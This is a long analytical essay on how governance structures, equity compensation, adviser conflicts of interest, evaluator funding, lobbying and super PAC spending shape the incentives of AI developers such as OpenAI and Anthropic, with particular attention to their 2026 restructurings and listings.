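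But the rule depends on the people who apply it. At the time of the restructuring, nearly every Foundation director also sat on the PBC's board, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. The attorneys general required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors hold no seat on the PBC's board. They can also take OpenAI to court if it breaks the agreement, a form of public enforcement that an ordinary PBC doesn't face.

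Musk had asked a court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and award up to $134 billion. His suit, filed in 2024, claimed that the two men had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed those claims, along with one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission. Musk said he would appeal. A claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law remained open.

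The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. Lawyers choose arguments that help their client, but OpenAI still told a court that rivalry had changed who owned the company.

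### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's design gives its investors even less say. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of shares in the company's S-1. In the table, general matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
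| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped to design the trust, calls it a "purpose trust". An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as a family's children, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so somebody else has to hold its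 trustees to account. At Anthropic, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can do so, but the public can't, even though the trust exists for its benefit.

The 2023 design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time because Anthropic expected the need for commitment to grow as its technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the S-1, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A 75% requirement, for example, would protect the trust from Google or Amazon acting alone but perhaps not from all the big investors acting together.

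The founders have become the more important power. Each of the seven has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its 50.1% of the vote, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Those four would win even if every other shareholder opposed them. The founders' ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, for a group total of about 61%. Selling those shares would not reduce the 50.1%.

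The founders cannot dismiss the directors the trust elects. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is independent of outside investors but not of the people whose work it is supposed to check. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

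According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the board. For now, because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, where she can help choose candidates for the board that supervises her and her brother.

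### Google, Meta and SpaceX

None of the other large American developers has a body like the trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, in 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg had roughly 60% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Zuckerberg and Musk are also the chief executives of the companies they control, whereas Page and Brin could have the board replace Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

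### If the chief executive wants to wait

Suppose a chief executive decides, for safety reasons, to hold back a finished model for six months. If the model would have earned $2 billion of profit a month, the delay costs $12 billion. In an ordinary company without a controlling shareholder, the board could overrule the decision at its next meeting. Investors who objected could nominate rival directors, but they might have to wait for the annual meeting, and by then the six months could be over. A lawsuit would take even longer and would probably fail.

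OpenAI's shareholders would have no legal way to force a release. The Foundation picks the directors, who are not allowed to weigh the $12 billion when deciding a question of safety. But OpenAI would have an operating loss of around $27 billion during the delay at its latest quarterly rate, even if nothing else changed. Investors could end the delay without winning a vote by making new money conditional on an earlier release, and staff could do so by leaving for a rival, as they threatened to do in 2023.

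Anthropic's board could order the delayed release or replace Dario Amodei. Either seems unlikely unless the directors thought the delay pointless, because the board's majority answers to a trust that exists partly to resist commercial pressure. Google and Amazon have large stakes but almost no vote. Public investors cannot outvote the founders. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue, but would have to show that no sensible board would have waited. Anthropic warned investors in the S-1 that its mission might lead it to delay or give up opportunities. Axios suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's duty to that mission, but a lower price would not reverse the decision.

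Pichai could delay a Gemini model only as long as Page and Brin tolerated it. If Zuckerberg or Musk delayed a model, no one inside their companies would have the votes to stop them. Because they head ordinary companies, they would be wise to justify the delay by its long-term benefit to shareholders, and this would not be hard to do.

### If the chief executive wants to release

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model that the safety staff think is dangerous. OpenAI has the most direct way to stop the release, because the Foundation's safety and security committee can order a halt. This works only if the staff's warning reaches the committee and its members are willing to confront a chief executive whom OpenAI's employees once brought back against the board's wishes.

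Anthropic staff who object to a model's release could go to the board's safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The full board could then forbid the release. If the board refused, the trustees could replace the directors they elect, but they cannot block a model or fire Amodei themselves. They would have to learn of the problem, remove directors, appoint new ones and wait for the new board to act, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain major board actions, but this would help only if the release were one of those actions.

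*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary, considers what could delay a developer's next training run: the company's own safety policy, its customers, its compute suppliers, its public shareholders or the trust. The author rules out all but the trust. The author also dismisses a board's power to fire the chief executive as meant for something else, unless the board answers to more than the share price. That underrates boards in general, because directors can tell the chief executive to wait and would need to fire him or her only for refusing.

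At Google, Meta and SpaceX, a board could also give that order, but the founders could replace the directors who gave it. Safety staff would have to persuade the founders, alert a regulator or resign. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. Altman acknowledged the criticism, but OpenAI continued to release models. One resignation puts much less pressure on a company than the employees' mass threat to resign that restored Altman. A similar threat aimed at stopping a profitable release would also be harder to organise, since many employees would be risking the value of their own shares.

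### Protection from the market, or no one to say no

Supporters of founder control think it protects safety work. Investors who bought at a high price may want fast growth, and a founder who cannot lose a shareholder vote can refuse them. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". It also said the structure would make a hostile takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The argument for founder control is strongest if founders care more about safety than their shareholders do.

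Shareholders sometimes want a company to be more careful than its founders do. The Straits Times points to Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings, but Meta resisted, and Zuckerberg's votes protected it from them. Similarly, if Anthropic's founders decided they had to release a risky model to stay ahead of OpenAI, a worried pension fund could not outvote them. The trust could still act through the board, a check that Meta lacks.

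Founder control does not protect a company from losing customers. A business can move its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI regardless of who holds the votes at Anthropic.

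## What founders and employees stand to gain

The founders who control Anthropic own shares in it, and so do many of the people who train and test its models. If releasing a model sooner raises the share price, they all become richer. Even so, some people in the industry have been willing to give up large sums because of safety concerns.

### How staff get shares and sell them

AI developers pay engineers partly in equity. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price agreed now. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, an employee who uses an option to buy a $50 share for $10 gains $40.

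Employees earn their equity gradually, a process called vesting. On a common four-year schedule, an engineer granted 20,000 shares receives 5,000 after a year and the rest over the next three, but gets nothing if they leave after 11 months. OpenAI's terms may differ from one employee to another.

Staff gain when the company grows and can lose a great deal by leaving before their shares vest. Suppose an Anthropic engineer had 20,000 vested shares when the company listed. They were worth $1.66 million at the offer price of $83, $1.48 million at the late-November low of $73.85, and $2.52 million at $126 on 4 December. The rise from the low added more than $1 million before tax in less than two weeks. A colleague with half of the same grant still unvested would have given up 10,000 shares, worth $1.26 million, by resigning on 4 December.

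Founders' and employees' gains depend on the price of each share rather than the value of the whole company. If a company with 1 billion shares at $100 each sells 250 million new shares at the same price, its valuation rises from $100 billion to $125 billion, but the shares its founders and employees hold are worth the same as before.

Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares until it arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy them at a set price. In November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale at risk, so the staff had a financial reason to want him back. In October 2025, according to press reports citing unnamed sources, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation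 of $500 billion.

OpenAI's staff must wait longer for a stock-market listing. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, Altman says that, given everything happening with safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The company was also struggling to get the valuation it wanted, so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

Even after a company lists, insiders may have to wait to sell under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period so that their shares don't flood the market. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many will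 then wait 60 days before the sale. The founders must hold most of their shares for up to a year, though they can sell up to 29% after about six months (Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the full schedule).

The 60-day wait makes it hard for an employee to profit by rushing out a model just before selling shares. It has less effect on employees' general interest in a high share price, because most will sell their shares over several years.

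### Who owns what

The table values Anthropic shares at $126 and gives the kind of evidence behind each figure.

| Person | Holding or pay | Approximate value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of Anthropic's seven founders | 237 to 241 million shares | $30bn | Filing |
| Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief | 9.5 million shares, nearly all as options | Up to $1.2bn, less the cost of using the options | Filing |
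| Vas Narasimhan, Anthropic director | 176,050 shares | $22m | Filing |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Stake in OpenAI | Nearly $30bn | Press report |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI | More than $2bn | Court exhibit |
| Matt Deitke, Meta researcher | Pay over four years | $250m | Press report, unnamed sources |

Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, according to Financial Express, which cites the prospectus. No other existing holders sold shares in the offering. At $83 a share, each founder's sale came to about $280 million, so the founders would be very rich even if Anthropic's shares became worthless. That may make them less anxious about the price than an employee who has sold little.

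Before the filing, an unnamed source put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. He holds 3.6% of the Class A shares, according to the prospectus. But his stake is about 1.4% of the company if the total includes shares promised to staff and other investors, so the source may have used a different total.

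Narasimhan's shares matter because he sits on the board's safety and risk committee. The committee's other member, Chris Liddell, has RSUs worth about $1.2 million and told the company that he and his wife might buy up to $3 million more in shares.

### Altman's outside investments

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly and reportedly earns a salary of about $76,000 a year. Late in 2026 he said he should have listened to Brockman, who had urged him to take equity. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* also reports that he had earlier called having no equity a "big trust-destroying thing". He presumably meant that people who see no ordinary financial motive look for a hidden one.

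In May 2026 Elon Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI and in which Sam Altman had invested. At the end of 2025 Altman held stakes worth $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. He had already sold his shares in Reddit, which were worth more than $600 million when the company listed in 2024.

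Altman's investment in Helion raises the most serious conflict of interest. He first invested in 2015, and in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to consider working with Helion and vouched for the deal. Helion, which has yet to earn any revenue, agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy in future. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign the agreement. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies discussed a larger deal. If OpenAI needs more electricity, Helion is more likely to sell it some, so Altman can profit from OpenAI's growth without owning OpenAI shares.

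The other items on the list matter less. Musk's lawyer also asked about a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents, and a congressional committee asked Altman how the company prevents conflicts of interest. These questions are mainly about whether OpenAI chose the right suppliers on fair terms rather than how fast it releases models.

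### Meta's offers to researchers

AI companies trying to move quickly also compete for staff with large pay offers. In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few leadership jobs paid so much. The New York Times later reported that Deitke, then 24, had turned down about $125 million before accepting about $250 million.

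A company with a rising share price can match such offers with fewer shares if new staff expect each one to gain value. If its shares stagnate, it may have to pay more or lose people to its rivals. Managers who fear losing researchers therefore have another reason to keep up, even if the researchers don't care much about money.

Amodei said in July 2025 that many Anthropic employees had turned down Meta's offers and that he would not raise individuals' pay to match them. Their refusal suggests that they valued Anthropic's mission or colleagues, but staying also turned out well for them financially. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and by December 2026 it was worth more than $1.6 trillion. Employees could not have counted on that increase in 2025, though they may well have expected large gains.

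### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, risked losing shares that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he believed he would lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His case is some of the best evidence that safety concerns can outweigh money, because he decided before the public knew about the agreements and before OpenAI changed its policy.

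Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision, which he said he hadn't known about. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. They also let the company exclude former staff from tender offers, which could have left them with valuable shares they couldn't sell. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

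The case shows how equity can affect safety without making anyone work faster. A researcher who thought a release was unsafe had a financial reason to keep quiet, which made it harder for outsiders to learn of the danger. That July, Anthropic said some of its own severance agreements had also barred criticism, and that it would not enforce those clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

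In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on developers to let staff report risks without retaliation. California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Under the Act, developers may not punish employees who manage critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about certain catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Other engineers still rely mainly on older laws that protect reports of illegal conduct, but a dangerous release may be legal. The law also doesn't compensate employees for the unvested shares they give up if they resign in protest.

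### Founders who promise to give their money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion at the offer price, and at $126 a share they would be worth about $170 billion. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the S-1 calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

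There is some reason to think Anthropic's founders are sincere about their 80% giving pledge. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which charities could do the most good. However, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder who kept the promise would still have about $6 billion and would need only 2% of their original shares to keep a vote in Founder LLC.

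About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation scheme. The company matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, reportedly starting at $124.50 a share. Anthropic owns the fund outright. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express (*From Carnegie to Claude*) that this leaves the decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary.

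Even a binding pledge wouldn't remove the incentive to grow. Someone who wants to pay for vaccines or safety research can pay for more when the share price rises, and the rise from $83 to $126 added nearly $58 billion to the value of the founders' pledges. The pledges, if kept, are good evidence against personal greed but weak evidence that the founders care less about growth.

### Staff who leave or ask for a slower pace

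In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers quit, saying there was a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. NDTV reported that one of them, Jacob Coxon, left before his equity had vested. Anthropic was preparing to go public within months, so he must have known that waiting could make him rich.

Leaving a company over safety doesn't always mean giving up money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety, and each now has a stake as large as Brockman's. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. A resignation is better evidence of conviction when the person gives up shares and doesn't join or start a rival.

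More than 1,100 industry employees signed a call for pacing in 2026. Many of them probably own shares, so the letter is evidence that staff don't simply want their companies to go as fast as possible. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. If every developer slowed down together, no signatory's company would fall behind, and the companies might save money on training. Someone who cared only about money could therefore support a joint slowdown but oppose their own company slowing down alone.

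### What research on pay and risk can show

Economists have long suspected that stock options encourage risk-taking. Suppose a share costs $50 and a risky decision is equally likely to move it to $75 or $25. A shareholder breaks even on average, but someone with an option to buy at $50 gains $25 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, for an average gain of $12.50.

Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend tested whether stock options lead chief executives to take more risk in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017). They used pay plans that set grants several years ahead, so a sudden increase in options was unlikely to be a response to the company's current prospects. A 10% increase in new options made the company's share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile, largely because the company borrowed more.

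Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015) that companies were more likely to have product-safety problems when their chief executives received more of their pay in options, though the link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder. The study can't rule out that companies that take more risks also choose to pay in options.

Other evidence points towards less research rather than faster research. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that research spending grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's equity was about to vest. At an AI developer, the same behaviour could mean releasing the current model early or postponing an expensive training run for the next one.

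None of these studies covers frontier developers or the researchers who test their models. The theory also applies poorly to Anthropic's founders, because less than 1% of their holdings are options. Rao's holdings are nearly all options, but if he received them when the shares were much cheaper, a fall in the price would now cost him almost as much as it would cost a shareholder. If an accident cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $3 billion. That gives the founders a strong reason to avoid accidents that would lower the share price, but not accidents that would mostly harm other people.

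## Advisers, officials, evaluators and political spending

When an AI accident would mostly harm people outside the company, governments are responsible for making the company take care. Some people who advise governments on AI have invested in it, and several former officials now have governance roles at AI developers. Developers' executives and investors also spend heavily on elections, sometimes on opposite sides.

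### How an adviser could change a release date

An adviser with ties to both a company and a government could pass on information. An official who knew that chip export rules would tighten in March could warn a developer to order in February. A message showing that the company knew early and acted on it would be good evidence of such a leak.

The adviser could also help write favourable rules. If a draft law required 60 days of outside testing before release and the final law required none, some models could come out two months sooner. Comparing the drafts would show what changed, and emails might show who asked for the change. But it would matter whether the adviser opposed such rules before owning any shares, and whether developers would have tested for 60 days anyway.

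A company can also gain credibility from an adviser's reputation. Regulators may ask fewer questions of a developer with a retired general on its board, and worried customers may be easier to reassure. Evidence of this would be statements from people who cited the appointment as a reason for trusting the company. Such statements are hard to find because people seldom write down why they didn't object to something.

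### Technology investors in the White House

David Sacks, a partner at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency after the 2024 election. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that let him stay at Craft but limited him to 130 days of government work in any 12 months. US law bars such employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver after finding their financial interest too small to influence them.

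Sacks received two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. White House lawyers wrote that he had sold, or was selling, most of his holdings in both fields. That November the New York Times reported that he still had stakes, directly or through Craft, in 449 companies with ties to AI. The waivers didn't give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales, so outsiders couldn't work out how much he stood to gain. His spokeswoman said the claim that he had a conflict of interest was false and that government ethics officials had decided which kinds of AI companies he had to sell his stakes in.

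Sacks reached his 130-day limit in March 2026 and left the post, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but doesn't run policy. He still seems to have influence. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from September, called him a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him saying that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic".

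*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of Sacks by the watchdog Revolving Door Project, argues that he steered policy to the industry's benefit. The government did loosen limits on selling AI chips to China while he was in the post, but that mainly helped chip makers such as Nvidia and the Chinese rivals of American developers, so it is weak evidence that he was acting to benefit Craft's start-ups. His investments also need not have caused his advice, since an investor who believes that regulation holds technology back will tend both to buy technology shares and to recommend light rules.

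Sriram Krishnan, who became a White House AI adviser in 2025, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI. The president is exempt from the federal conflict-of-interest law. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the Trump family's businesses have become intertwined with the AI boom. Recent presidents put their assets in a blind trust, whose manager invests without telling the owner what it holds. Trump has not done this, and he has kept trading shares while resisting calls to slow AI down. That is a clear conflict of interest, but he also opposes regulation in industries where he has no known stake.

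### Eric Schmidt and the AI commission

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the president. He owned billions of dollars' worth of shares in Google's parent company. In 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, a few months before the commission closed.

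The commission's members disclosed their finances to ethics officials, but the public could not see the forms. Schmidt's spokesperson told CNBC that Schmidt had followed all the rules. Private disclosure lets an ethics official tell a member to stay out of a particular decision, but it doesn't help readers of the commission's report judge its advice.

In its final report, the commission urged the government to raise yearly spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion by 2026, and Congress wrote some of the commission's other proposals into law. Almost anyone who owned AI companies would gain from such spending, but Schmidt was one of 15 members, and many people without AI shares also supported it. Showing that his investments affected the pace of AI development would require evidence that the commission made a recommendation it would not have made under another chairman, and that a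 developer moved faster because of it. Nobody has published evidence of either.

### Advisers to the British government

Ian Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, before the British government chose him in June 2023 to lead the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The government said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build large general-purpose models. A sale is a stronger safeguard than a waiver because the adviser no longer gains when the company does. Two months before his appointment, Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that developers should slow down, even though he had a stake in Anthropic, which he disclosed in the essay.

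Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in young technology companies. The plan, published in January 2025, called for publicly owned AI computing capacity to increase at least twentyfold by 2030. It would help the kind of start-ups Entrepreneur First invests in, but it would help their competitors just as much. Clifford left his post as the prime minister's AI adviser in summer 2025, citing personal reasons.

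Rishi Sunak, who had created Hogarth's taskforce as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs saw a risk that the companies would gain unfair access and influence. It barred him from lobbying the British government for them until July 2026, two years after he left office. Sunak said he would advise on world affairs and the economy rather than British policy, and would give his pay to charity. The lobbying ban did not cover what he already knew, such as how British officials think about testing models, although that knowledge goes out of date fairly quickly.

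### Former officials who join developers

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after leaving the military. He also joined its safety and security committee. US law bars generals of his rank from lobbying the Defense Department for two years after they retire. Nakasone said OpenAI's mission matched his own values, and the company said he would help it protect its systems. Edward Snowden, who leaked the agency's secrets in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal of the public.

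Nakasone could either slow OpenAI down or speed it up. He knows how foreign spies steal secrets, which might lead him to delay a model until OpenAI could protect it. He could also make the company more acceptable to the military. OpenAI won its agreement with the Defense Department a year after he joined, but the timing alone doesn't show that he helped. Technology executives have also joined the military, as when the US Army Reserve commissioned some from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as officers in 2025.

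Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, has joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so he has less reason to want a fast release than a director with shares, such as the former White House official Chris Liddell. Bernanke is an economist rather than an AI specialist, so he could not easily judge a safety test himself. His most obvious contributions are his judgement about institutions and a name that investors and governments trust.

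### Who pays the people who test the models

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. If a developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator may worry about losing the next contract if it reports bad results. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied the same problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was above it.

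The researchers chose a group of factories at random, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was really over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered, but it is good evidence that an auditor whom the client hires and pays can be badly biased. AI evaluators may be less prone to this bias because many want a reputation among researchers who would notice a poor test.

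The best-known dispute over money and AI testing concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) made up of hundreds of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding the same day. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it, and a public dispute followed in January 2025.

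OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. It had promised verbally not to train on them, and Epoch withheld the solutions to some problems to check. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI's own test had used a different model, more computing power and another version of the problem set, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

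FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger, so a generous score might have helped OpenAI impress investors but could not have hidden a safety problem. Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start about industry funding and who could see the problems they wrote.

Other evaluators do not take payment from developers for their evaluations. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, is funded by donations, though it accepts free access to models and computing credits. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded. In late 2025, a group of evaluators including METR agreed on a common standard, AEF-1, for independence, access and openness in outside tests.

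Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. A developer can still withdraw access to its models, which METR needs more than it needs any one donation. Donors can also have a financial stake in a developer. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of the charity that has supported much of Epoch's work, was an early investor in Anthropic. If Anthropic's founders and staff keep their giving pledges, more of the money for AI safety research will come from people who own Anthropic shares. The developers' recent promise to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, will raise the question of who pays them.

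### Lobbying

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI's total rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, much of it on subjects other than AI. The reports list the bills that lobbyists worked on and the agencies they contacted, but companies don't have to reveal which side they took.

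AI developers have often disagreed publicly about regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test for catastrophic risks and held them liable for some failures. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed the California law that now protects staff who report dangers, while OpenAI urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

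In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that Sacks and others on the White House AI team themselves came from wealthy technology interests. Amodei replied that the California law spares start-ups because its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply is convincing for that law, but a stricter one could still benefit Anthropic if it slowed OpenAI more than Anthropic.

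### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025, raised more than $125 million that year. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* also lists Joe Lonsdale and Alex Karp, co-founders of the data company Palantir. By spring 2026 the total had passed $140 million, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*.

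Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties who oppose separate AI rules in each state. Its sister non-profit has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state AI laws. If Congress did so without passing equivalent federal rules, developers would have fewer legal reasons to spend time on safety. But the effect on release dates might be small, because the main state laws require published safety plans and incident reports rather than a waiting period.

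In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and argued that vast sums had gone to groups opposed to them. It gave another $20 million in July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Public First Action's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That is a small amount for Anthropic, which takes in $40 million about every five hours at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also said in February that the money was meant to "ensure America leads the AI race", so even those campaigning for more regulation aren't asking the United States to fall behind.

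Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has stipulated that its money must not go to elections. This restriction may make little difference. If a group planned to spend $40 million on public education anyway, a gift restricted to education frees $40 million from other donors for campaigning. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PACs. Anthropic has set up a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates of both parties and relies on voluntary staff donations of up to $5,000 (*Anthropic ramps up its political activities with a new PAC*).

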